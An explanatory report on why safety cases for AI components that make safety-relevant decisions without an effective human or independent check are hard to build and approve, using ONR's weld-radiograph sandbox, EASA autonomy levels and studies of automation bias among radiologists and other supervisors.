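# Why safety cases for AI systems that make safety-relevant decisions alone have been hard to obtain or approve

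## What a safety case is and who has to accept it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, the operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms write one before they start up a hazardous system and keep it current while the system runs. Many of these systems already make safety decisions with no person involved. For example, a conventional protection system shuts down a reactor by itself when a temperature or pressure crosses a set limit. Engineers increasingly use artificial intelligence to advise people, but a component that learned its behaviour from data has seldom been approved where its errors could do serious harm and its output takes effect before a person or an independent device could catch a mistake.

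Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, date safety cases to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted them in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross and Clapham disasters, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. Safety cases came with a different kind of regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal rather than checking compliance with detailed design rules. The operator, who knows the plant best, chooses how to reach the goal and has to show that the choice works. The British nuclear regime therefore doesn't ban neural networks, but developers have no checklist they could complete to prove one safe.

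Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking, and that a case can become mere paperwork. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator, has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case. In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), an official says a safety case is meant to be "a practical tool used by dutyholders to manage risk". A dutyholder is the organisation legally responsible for safety, usually the operator.

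### An example: reading X-rays of welds

Builders of nuclear plants X-ray their welds to find pores, wormholes and places where the metal failed to fuse, because a bad weld can leak radioactive material. A human radiographer currently reads the films. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a proposal for AI to read them first. (In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a technology together before anyone applies to use it.) One AI component would separate films with defects from cleared films, and another would classify the defects as acceptable or actionable. A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared ones. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is behind the Hinkley Point C power station, took part in the weld exercise, which estimated the benefit at around £20 million for a typical new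 plant.

The potential leak is the hazard, meaning a situation that could cause harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

Part of the safety case might claim that the AI reader finds actionable defects dependably enough for its role in the inspection. The evidence would be results from a test on radiographs with known defects. The argument linking the evidence to the claim would be that the industry already accepts a method that detects 90% of actionable defects at 95% statistical confidence, that the test films resemble the ones the plant will produce, and that other independent protections would also have to fail before a missed defect hurt anyone.

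Meeting the target takes only 29 test defects if the reader finds them all, because a reader with a true detection rate of 90% or lower would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. If it misses one, the test needs 46 defects. The weak point of the argument is that this calculation holds only if the test films are a fair sample of the plant's future welds. ONR points out that high-quality manufacturing leaves few real defects to collect.

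The weld reader is a supervised machine-learning model. Its developers collect radiographs, and people label each one with the right answer. A training algorithm runs the images through the model, compares the outputs with the labels and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the errors. The developers check progress during training on validation data, often a sample of the training collection, and afterwards measure performance on test data that was not used in training. They then fix the parameters, so the model labels new images without learning from them. Some models keep learning in service, but Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), research that ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy, excludes them because the developer would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is likely to be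 infeasible in most cases. Even when the model is fixed, no engineer wrote the rule that separates a crack from a scratch, so the labelled images are the closest thing to a specification.

ONR and its partners drafted mock assurance cases to discuss the proposals, built around three claims: the system's requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in the future.

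For the weld reader, defining the requirements means stating which flaws require action on which kinds of weld and film. It also means choosing a balance between missed defects, which endanger people, and false alarms, which lead to rework. Testing has to show whether the reader meets these requirements at the start. In the proposal, the developers train and test the models only on images of defects, so the test can measure how often the reader misses a defect but not how often it would flag a sound weld. The false alarm rate has to come from another source.

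The claim about the future is the least familiar to engineers of conventional software. Even when a model is fixed, the images it receives change as equipment ages or a contractor adopts a different welding procedure. The operator therefore needs a way to detect such changes and a policy on when to retest. ONR expects this policy to be proportionate, since not every change calls for complete revalidation. Adelard is more pessimistic and argues that changing anything that goes into training is likely to require revalidating the whole model, since even the order of the training data can alter the result significantly. If Adelard is right, a small correction to an AI component can require nearly as much assurance work as the original.

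### How safe is safe enough

The strength of evidence that a safety case needs depends on what the system protects people from. Standards express this through integrity levels, which require greater dependability as the consequences of failure become more serious. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. A protective function that acts on demand must fail on fewer than one demand in ten to reach level 1, and on fewer than one in ten thousand to reach level 4. The standard does not grade weld inspection this way, but by comparison, a reader that misses one defect in ten would be at the threshold of level 1, the lowest level. Inspection already has the same target, which the industry can accept because inspection is one protection among several.

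British law also requires the dutyholder to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so meeting a fixed numerical target is not enough. The dutyholder must adopt every further safety measure unless its cost and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In practice, inspectors rely heavily on established good practice when they judge whether the dutyholder has done enough.

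ALARP can work in favour of AI. Adelard accepts that a component less reliable than conventional software might still be justified if it removes more risk than it introduces and the remaining risk is tolerable. This is hard to show for the sandbox's other group of proposals, on nuclear waste. Workers who sort waste by hand, with a gamma-ray check, currently send nothing to the wrong category. The AI that would replace their visual search has a detection performance of about 80%, and the proposal keeps a separate gamma detector to verify what the AI picks out. Sorting accuracy alone would not justify the AI, so the argument would have to rest on other gains, such as faster clearance of old waste and fewer people near radioactive material. ONR allows operators to count benefits over a plant's whole lifetime, but warns that real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives is often scarce.

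### Three routes to use

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual path of a safety case. The developer writes it, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker acts on it. All three assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Industries differ greatly in who the decision-maker is and whether the decision comes before or after the system enters use.

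In some industries, a regulator must agree before work can begin. An operator needs a licence from ONR to run a nuclear site in Britain, and that licence has 36 standard conditions, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). Inspectors use ONR's Safety Assessment Principles to help them assess the operator's safety cases. ONR is revising these principles and expects the final version in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). A software supplier may take on some of the work of governance, but ONR (2024) holds that the operator, as dutyholder, remains legally accountable.

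Elsewhere, an independent body examines the product's design, usually against a published standard, and issues a certificate that buyers and authorities rely on. This route needs an adequate standard. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) says that AI standards, despite recent advances, are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing deployed systems.

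Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its own product meets the rules and puts it on the market, and the authorities intervene later if something goes wrong. American carmakers certify their vehicles this way, and the federal regulator can order a recall afterwards. The manufacturer may still write a safety case, but no outsider has to accept it before the product goes on sale.

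Real regimes mix these elements. ONR, for example, also inspects and enforces after it has given permission. But the route to acceptance largely determines when a weak argument is discovered. An accident may be the first sign if the manufacturer certifies itself. If a regulator must approve in advance, there may be no public trace of the weakness, because the company sees the difficulty and never applies. A small number of approvals therefore doesn't imply that regulators have refused many applications. ONR acknowledges that some companies become overly conservative because of preconceived ideas about what a regulator will accept.

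### Hard to obtain and hard to approve

An AI system can lack an approved safety case because the developer cannot build the argument or because the regulator has no basis for accepting it. Fixing one problem may do little to fix the other.

In British nuclear practice, the justification of a computer-based safety system has two parts, according to Adelard. The developer demonstrates "production excellence", meaning good practice at every stage from specification to commissioning. Independent assessors then examine the finished system through "confidence-building measures". With conventional software, the developer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the assessors can inspect that code. With a trained model, there is little to trace or inspect. The assessors can often do little more than feed it inputs and look at the outputs, and for images or video there are far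 too many possible inputs to cover. The safety case is hard to obtain because the evidence that both parts require does not exist, and diligence alone will not produce it.

An operator that buys its AI needs evidence from the supplier about training data and performance, and ONR expects that intellectual property disputes may make this evidence harder to obtain.

Even when a developer has assembled thorough tests, data records and analyses, the inspector still has to decide whether they are enough, normally by comparing them with what good engineers have done before. For AI in nuclear plants, ONR describes good practice as emerging and "yet to be validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny". The problem is circular, because methods become recognised through use, but use in a serious role needs approval, which relies on recognised methods. Sandboxes and gradual introduction are two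 attempts to break this circle. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* lists phased deployment, to build confidence and experience, among the recommendations of an earlier sandbox pilot.

Committees could resolve this second kind of difficulty by writing standards, but Adelard gives a reason to doubt that it is the whole difficulty. Good software practice keeps faults out at each stage and catches those that slipped through the stage before. That depends on a traceable link between what the designers intended and what the system does, which most machine-learning models lack. Agreed standards would therefore help the inspector but leave much of the developer's problem in place.

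### ONR's position in 2024 and 2026

In April 2024 ONR reported that the British civil nuclear sector had made "no use of AI in the delivery of critical nuclear safety or security functions". ONR was already regulating some early uses of AI, and it welcomed the industry's growing interest in using more.

Two years later ONR summarised the research it had commissioned from Adelard. The research had been "unable to identify suitable ways to assure safety and security" where a failure of the AI would have significant consequences. ONR added that it was now seeing signs that suitable safety and architectural design "may enable the demonstration of an adequate level of safety" in some applications.

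These two statements are compatible because one concerns the AI and the other the system around it. Adelard says an AI component cannot currently be made as reliable as conventional software, because specifications are incomplete and tests cover too little. These reasons support the slightly narrower conclusion in Adelard's closing summary, that nobody can currently show that a component is that reliable. A particular model might be very dependable, but a safety case has to demonstrate it. An architecture that keeps people safe even when the AI is wrong reduces how reliable the AI itself must be shown to be.

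ONR's 2026 position is cautious even where it is optimistic. The regulator does not name the applications it means, and it states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position. The sandbox found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but in some of them other steps in the workflow partly made up for the AI's mistakes, so the finding is weak evidence about an AI that works without such steps. Adelard places the nuclear industry early in the first of three phases of preparation and expects the first acceptances in low-integrity applications. It advises developing and trialling assurance methods on systems with limited control before attempting fully autonomous ones.

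## What it means for an AI to decide alone

An AI decides alone when its output affects safety and no person or independent safeguard can catch an error before it does harm. Engineers and regulators more often speak of autonomy, which can mean that the system chooses the action, that nobody has the power to overrule it, that nobody could overrule it in time, or that no later safeguard would stop a mistake. Systems often meet some of these conditions but not others, so anyone who treats them as equivalent in a safety case may claim protection that does not exist.

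### Selection, override, time and safeguards

It is usually easy to see who selects the action, but an AI can in effect decide alone even when a person makes the final choice. ONR's sandbox included an AI that analyses video of radioactive sludge as it drops, estimates how runny the sludge is and advises an operator how far to fill a storage skip. The operator makes the final choice, but can reject a wrong estimate only if other evidence, such as the look of the sludge or a second measurement, shows it is wrong. Without such evidence, an error in the AI's estimate carries into the operator's decision.

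A person may be able to override an AI's decision even when the AI selects the action. For example, a pilot may be able to break off an approach after an AI has decided to land. But the ability to override is of little use without enough time to do it. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, points out that people may be technically able to verify an AI's output but unable to do so within a reasonable time.

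Safeguards such as an interlock, a second sensor or a mechanical stop can prevent harm even if no one notices that the AI was wrong. A safeguard must be independent, meaning that it must not fail for the same reason as the AI. A second neural network trained on the same radiographs, for example, may well miss the same defects.

An AI therefore decides alone if no person or device is in a position to stop its wrong outputs from causing harm. A person must have the authority, information and time to stop the error, and a device must be independent and act soon enough. If either is present, the AI does not decide alone, however much it does by itself. This test does not cover how often people catch the errors. A radiographer who sees every film, for example, may still overlook what the AI overlooked.

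Whether an AI decides alone can also depend on the kind of error, even within the same system. In the sandbox's waste-sorting proposal, a gamma detector checks the items that the AI picks out. If the AI picks out a harmless item by mistake, the detector can correct the error. An item that the AI overlooks never reaches the detector, so if it is highly radioactive, it goes out with the milder waste unless a later step finds it. Describing this sorter simply as "AI with an independent check" would therefore be misleading.

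An AI can also affect safety without controlling anything dangerous. The three regulators describe an AI that analyses maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, the reactor trips after it, and the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. The AI does not decide alone, because the protection system still backs it up, but it reduces the safety margin that system provides.

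### The scales that regulators use

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much authority the user keeps. Authority means the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval.

| EASA level | What the AI does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Make every decision |
| 1B | Supports the choice between options | Make every decision |
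| 2A | Carries out actions under the user's direction | Check every decision and stop any action |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions in relative independence | Monitor the AI and stop any action |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Override when an alert calls for it |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing, because no user is involved |

Each system gets one level, based on the most authority it can ever have. An AI that works under close supervision for most of a flight but takes over completely for the landing is classified by its authority during the landing. Applicants who are unsure have to assume the higher level. These rules are cautious, but the levels do not measure how long a user has to react, and they do not account for safeguards that involve no user, which EASA covers in a separate safety assessment.

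In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its job) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a degree that matches the risk.

Europe is still far from having rules for Level 3, the top of the scale, where the user is remote or absent. EASA's first rule proposal on AI, published in November 2025, prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). In June 2026, EASA opened a draft concept paper on Level 3 for comment (EASA, 2026). According to a blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), one idea in the draft is an independent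 oversight system that takes the place of the absent user.

Adelard's route map for ONR describes four levels of autonomy. An informative system supplies data, and an advisory system suggests actions that an operator must actively accept. A system with limited control takes simple actions that an operator can veto. A fully autonomous system plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems, probably with little oversight. Adelard rates the risk as low for the first two, medium for limited control and high for full autonomy, but warns that an informative system could still be very risky if it misled operators about a critical decision.

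This scale is weak because it treats how much the AI can do and how closely someone watches it as if they always changed together. An AI that only closes one valve has a very limited scope, but it decides alone if nobody is watching and nothing backs it up. A robot that plans elaborate movements inside a sealed cell has a much wider scope, yet the walls may keep it from hurting anyone. Adelard gives a robot in an enclosed space as a case where full autonomy might be acceptable, and concedes that a real system may not fit a single category.

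Adelard's other risk table is more relevant here because it rates a system by how badly a failure would affect safety functions and by whether conventional monitors or people would notice it. A hard-to-detect failure with a minor effect gets a medium rating, the same as a detectable failure with a significant effect. Hard-to-detect failures include outputs that are wrong but plausible, which an operator has no reason to question.

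The three regulators' joint paper uses a grid with four regions to classify AI by its autonomy and the significance of its failure. In regions three and four, the AI's failure could significantly affect safety. In region three, people can verify the output before anyone acts on it, as when AI helps to design a safety system. Region four includes AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, where there may be no time for people to verify the output first. The regulators conclude that in region four either the AI has to function properly or more robust components have to make up for its failures. An AI decides alone when it is in region four and those components are missing. The grid only sorts cases and does not quantify risk, and the regulators present it as neither a requirement nor guidance.

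### Conventional systems already decide alone

For decades, regulators have approved conventional systems that take safety actions without waiting for a person, such as the protection system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The three nuclear regulators use this system as their example of automation, which follows rules set in advance. They distinguish it from AI-enabled autonomy, which can respond to situations nobody programmed it for. At Sizewell B in Suffolk, which has generated power since 1995, software performs the shutdown function and a separate hard-wired system backs it up. No human supervises the software, but strictly speaking, the system that decides alone is the software and its backup combined.

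An implanted defibrillator is a purer case of deciding alone. It senses the heart's electrical signal and delivers a shock when the rate and pattern of the beats meet criteria that engineers wrote and a doctor adjusted for the patient. Some devices also compare each beat with a stored template of the patient's normal rhythm, but engineers specified that comparison too. No clinician sees the signal before the device acts, and the patient may already be unconscious. No one can undo an unnecessary shock, and if the device misses a lethal rhythm, the patient depends on whoever is nearby. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such device in 1985.

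Lille's metro has carried passengers without drivers since 1983. On driverless lines, one set of functions drives the train. A second set, built to a higher integrity level, brakes any train that goes too fast or gets too close to the one ahead. These protection functions guard against errors in the driving functions, and their decision to brake is final. Staff in a control room watch the line, but the safety argument does not rely on them to prevent a collision.

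Garmin's Autoland takes over a light aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can activate it with a button, or it can activate itself. It then chooses an airport by weighing factors such as runway length, weather and fuel, flies there, lands and stops. The US Federal Aviation Administration first certified it in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. A pilot who recovers can switch it off, but passengers usually cannot fly, so the system decides alone while the pilot is incapacitated. Garmin does not present it as a machine-learning system.

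| | Advises a person | Decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Conventional** | A cockpit collision-avoidance system that tells the pilot to climb. Long approved. | Reactor trip, implanted defibrillator, metro train protection, Autoland with no pilot able to fly. Approved. |
| **Learned from data** | A weld reader whose films a radiographer also reads. Increasingly accepted. | A weld reader with no radiographer and no other protection behind it. Seldom approved where errors could do serious harm. |

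The difficulty therefore comes from combining learning with sole authority, rather than from either one alone. Developers of a conventional system that decides alone can write down the rule it follows and show that the code implements it. If a learned system only advises, the safety case relies partly on the person who makes the decision. A safety case for a learned system that decides alone cannot rely on either a written rule or a person's judgment.

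The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ as well as the technology. Stating a pressure limit is much easier than defining the difference between a harmful crack and a harmless mark on a film. Adelard observes that if someone could write an algorithm that always gave the right answer, conventional software would probably be the better choice. Designers use machine learning where correct behaviour is hard to specify, so part of the difficulty comes from the task and would arise with any technology.

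Safe states explain only some of the conventional approvals. A tripped reactor still needs cooling but is far safer than one running out of control, and a stopped train is usually safe. The defibrillator and Autoland have no comparable safe state, since withholding a shock can kill and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. They have explicit rules instead, and without these systems the patient would probably die and the aircraft would probably crash, so an imperfect system can still remove a great deal of risk.

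### The weld reader in three versions

The weld reader from ONR's sandbox can move from one side of the table to the other without any change to the AI. Its developers are building it in-house with two models that run in sequence. The system can pass a dangerous weld if the first model misses the defect or the second classifies a serious defect as acceptable. If the target of 90% detection at 95% confidence applies to the two models together, each must be correct about 95% of the time, since 0.95 × 0.95 is roughly 0.90.

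In the most cautious version, the AI marks suspected defects and a radiographer still reads every film. If the AI misses a crack, the radiographer could still catch it, so the AI acts as an adviser. This version also saves the least labour, which gives companies a reason to give the AI a larger role.

ONR's proposal goes further, since the radiographer checks only a sample of the cleared films. Elsewhere in its report, ONR describes a radiographer who checks only a sample of the AI's decisions, so some flagged films would also go unchecked by a person. The cleared films matter more for safety because they contain the defects the AI missed.

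Suppose a plant produces 1,000 films, of which 20 show an actionable defect, and the AI flags 18 of those. The radiographer decides what to do about the flagged films, but the two the AI missed go into the cleared pile. If the radiographer samples one cleared film in ten (an illustrative figure, since ONR gives none), there is about an 80% chance that neither missed film gets a second look. Sampling may reveal over a long period that the AI is getting worse, but the AI still decides alone on most films.

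Time is less of a problem here than in a cockpit, because a weld can safely wait for a radiographer as long as the check happens before the plant starts up. This could change if builders automate more of the process. ONR raises the possibility of robots that machine and weld concurrently. If the next operation began as soon as the AI cleared a film, a defect found later would be much more expensive to reach and repair.

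In the last version there is no radiographer, so the AI is the only reader. Whether it fully decides alone depends on whether other protections exist if the weld fails. ONR places the weld reader within defence in depth, meaning that other independent protections back it up. If a small pipe leaks into a sealed room with a working leak detector, the detector may still reveal the AI's mistake. A reactor pressure vessel is different, because designers provide no safety system that could cope with the vessel bursting. An AI that was the only inspector of a weld in that vessel would come as close to deciding alone as inspection work allows.

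The sandbox did not propose this. Its stated purpose was to support a gradual shift from AI with little autonomy or safety significance towards applications with more of both. According to the sandbox report, the discussions explored more ambitious options than the companies had first suggested. Also according to the report, using AI in a new application requires a fresh look at the assurance case, and experience may transfer less well if people rely on the AI more than before. A good record as an adviser would therefore not be enough to justify using the same model as sole reader.

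### Hard cases

An AI can decide alone even when a person is supervising it. Suppose a person watches an AI drive a car and can take the wheel at any moment. By EASA's criteria this would look like Level 2, because the user can intervene in every action. But at 30 metres a second, the car covers 60 metres in two seconds. The supervisor has only the time between the first visible sign of an error and the last moment at which anyone could prevent the harm. If the supervisor needs longer than that to notice the problem, understand it and act, the AI decides alone about that error. The same person may still be a safeguard against slower mistakes, such as taking the wrong exit towards a flooded road. A safety case should therefore claim credit for the supervisor only against errors that leave enough time to intervene.

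**A remote operator who waits for an alert.** EASA's example of the boundary with Level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when an alert comes in. If the AI raises the alert, the operator learns only of the problems that the AI detects. A drone that mistook a power line for open sky, for example, would raise no alert. Adelard makes a related point about confidence scores, which are usually part of the AI component or depend on its outputs, and so inherit many of its problems. An independent position monitor that warned the operator when a drone left its permitted area would be a better safeguard, but only against leaving that area. When an error triggers no alert, or triggers one too late, the drone decides alone even though an operator is on duty.

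**A triage tool whose negative results nobody reads.** A hospital uses AI to sort chest X-rays, and no radiologist sees the ones it calls normal. The tool resembles the weld reader with an even smaller sample. It advises on the X-rays it flags and decides alone on the rest. A hospital might avoid this by using the AI only to set the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so that someone eventually sees every one. That is usually enough to make the tool an adviser. But a patient with a collapsed lung may die if the AI puts their X-ray last and nobody reads it until morning. If the radiologist reads it too late to help, the AI has decided alone for that patient, even though a person read every X-ray.

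## What a human supervisor contributes to the argument

Safety cases for AI in serious roles usually depend on a human supervisor. According to Habli and colleagues, engineers who partly automate tasks such as diagnosis and driving have often relied on human oversight as a central way to reduce risk. In such a safety case, the AI makes mistakes at a known rate, and a competent person checks its output. The person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, meaning that the person is no more likely to err on a case the AI got wrong than on any other. Both will therefore rarely be wrong on the same case, and the remaining risk is tolerable.

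### The arithmetic of a second reader

The numbers in this version of the weld example are illustrative. The AI misses 10% of actionable defects, and a radiographer working independently catches 80% of those the AI misses.

| What the radiographer does | Share of the AI's misses caught | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 0% | 10% |
| Samples 5% of the films the AI cleared | 4% | 9.6% |
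| Reads every film, but the AI's verdict sways the reading | 40% | 6% |
| Reads every film independently | 80% | 2% |

A radiographer who samples 5% of the films the AI has cleared sees only 5% of the defects it missed. The radiographer catches 80% of those, or 4% of the AI's misses, which makes the system barely safer than it would be with no radiographer.

The independent radiographer also reduces the evidence the developer needs. To show directly, at 95% confidence, that a reader misses no more than 2% of defects, the developer would need to test it on 149 defects with no misses. For a limit of 10%, 29 defects with no misses are enough. When an independent radiographer backs up the AI, the AI has to meet only the 10% limit, and the operator can take the radiographer's 80% detection rate from ordinary test results. EASA's proposal to waive qualification for tools whose outputs someone fully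 and independently verifies follows the same logic.

This reduction in test defects depends on the radiographer and the AI missing defects independently. If they don't, the operator has to measure how often radiographers catch the defects that the AI misses. A test on 14 such defects, all of them caught, would support a catch rate of 80%. But an AI that misses one defect in ten has to read about 140 defects to produce 14 misses, so the operator would need nearly as many test defects as without a radiographer.

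### Defects that are hard for everyone

A person's errors and an AI's may not be independent even when the person never sees the AI's output, because some cases are hard for both. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied the open-source model Mirai to 114,229 mammograms that radiologists had already read without it. At one of the thresholds they tried, Mirai would have ruled out three-quarters of the mammograms, including 223 of the 864 with cancer.

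The radiologists had missed 82 of those 223 cancers (37%), but only 66 of the 641 that the AI would have kept for them to read (10%). If the errors had been independent, as the usual argument assumes, the radiologists would have missed about 38 of the 223, roughly half as many as they did. The data came from a single site, and the count of missed cancers includes any that doctors diagnosed within 12 months of a mammogram the radiologist had passed. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time.

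An AI and a radiographer probably tend to miss the same weld defects, because a fine crack at a bad angle to the X-ray beam leaves a mark that is faint to both. If the AI misses 10% of defects and the radiographer misses 20% overall but 40% of those the AI misses, 4% of all defects get through instead of 2%, even when the AI has no influence on the radiographer.

### How the AI's answer changes the check

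The AI's answer can also influence the person who is supposed to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would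 have done without AI.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) made that comparison on a task similar to the weld reader's. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with sham AI results that the experimenters had chosen. The sham results labelled four of the X-rays that showed lung cancer as normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the sham results, depending on how the experimenters presented them. At the highest of those rates, 3.3% of defects in the weld example would get through, compared with the 0.3% that would be estimated in a safety case based on the radiographer's unaided performance.

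The experiment was small, with five readers and four X-rays, and the true value behind the 33.0% could plausibly be anywhere from 21.5% to 46.9%. But an older mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, which the same paper cites, found an effect in the same direction. When a computer aid missed a cancer, 21% of the readers who used it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of a separate group who read without it. In those cases the aid roughly halved the detection rate, as in the table's row for the swayed radiographer.

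A film that the AI has cleared may be especially risky because the reader has no alert to evaluate. *MDEF-AI* uses the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to take the absence of an alert as positive evidence that the film is normal. This effect has been proposed but not measured. It has the awkward implication that the absence of an alert becomes more reassuring the more reliable the AI has been.

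Even people trained to evaluate AI output can be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the experimenters had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. Because the scores cover all six cases, the loss on the three flawed ones was probably larger.

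A person may even reach the right judgment and still act on the AI's wrong one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents read breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. When the AI was wrong and the resident still chose the correct diagnostic category, the resident changed the patient's management to fit the AI's estimate in 19.4% of cases.

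In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Mistakes in these studies would not have hurt anyone, so the participants may have checked less carefully than a radiographer would. Still, a safety case should not treat a supervisor's confidence as evidence that the supervision works.

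### Where the effect is smaller

The strength of automation bias varies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job.

Two pathology experiments fit this pattern. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 12 readings and corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's. They dropped a correct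 judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected their own mistake in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

Experience can also protect people from automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in brain scans. False alarms from the AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but made no difference to the very experienced readers. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were not so well protected, so an operator can't assume that experience will be enough.

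These experiments mostly measure how often AI advice misleads a person, but the weld argument depends on the share of the AI's misses that the person catches. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which either an AI or a radiologist marked each mammogram first, and a second radiologist who could see the marks made the final decision. The odds that the second reader would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. This seems to contradict automation bias, but the second readers mainly corrected the AI's false alarms,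 which are easier to check than missed cancers because the mark shows the reader where to look.

First readers, AI and human combined, missed a cancer in 52 readings. Second readers caught 20 of those (38%) but dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. That left 45 misses, only seven fewer than before the check. The study used an artificially high proportion of cancers and did not give readers earlier mammograms for comparison, so results in routine screening could differ.

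The usual calculation includes the AI errors that the supervisor corrects but omits the correct AI findings that the supervisor dismisses, as happened with the cancers. In the weld example, the AI correctly flags 90% of defects. If the radiographer wrongly cleared 4% of those, another 3.6% of all defects would get through, more than the 2% that the independent radiographer was supposed to leave undetected.

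### Attention, skill and reaction time

A supervisor who performs well in a test may do worse after months on the job. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Later researchers called this the vigilance decrement. It is worst in work where almost nothing needs correcting, such as supervising a good AI.

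In the earlier example of a plant with 1,000 films, the AI misses two of the 20 actionable defects. A radiographer who samples 5% of the cleared films reads about 49 from each batch and can expect to come across one missed defect every ten batches, or about one in 490 films. Airport security deals with a similar problem by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch. An operator could add films with known defects to the cleared pile for the same reasons.

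Skill also fades without practice. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves operators with the tasks designers could not automate and takes away the routine work that kept their skills sharp. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of fading skill among experienced endoscopists in Poland after their centres introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without AI, the endoscopists found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

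Adelard raises the same concern about a gradual loss of safety skills across the nuclear industry. For the weld reader, this means a radiographer's 80% catch rate measured before the AI was introduced may no longer hold five years later. If the safety case relies on the radiographer, the operator has to keep testing the radiographer as well as the AI.

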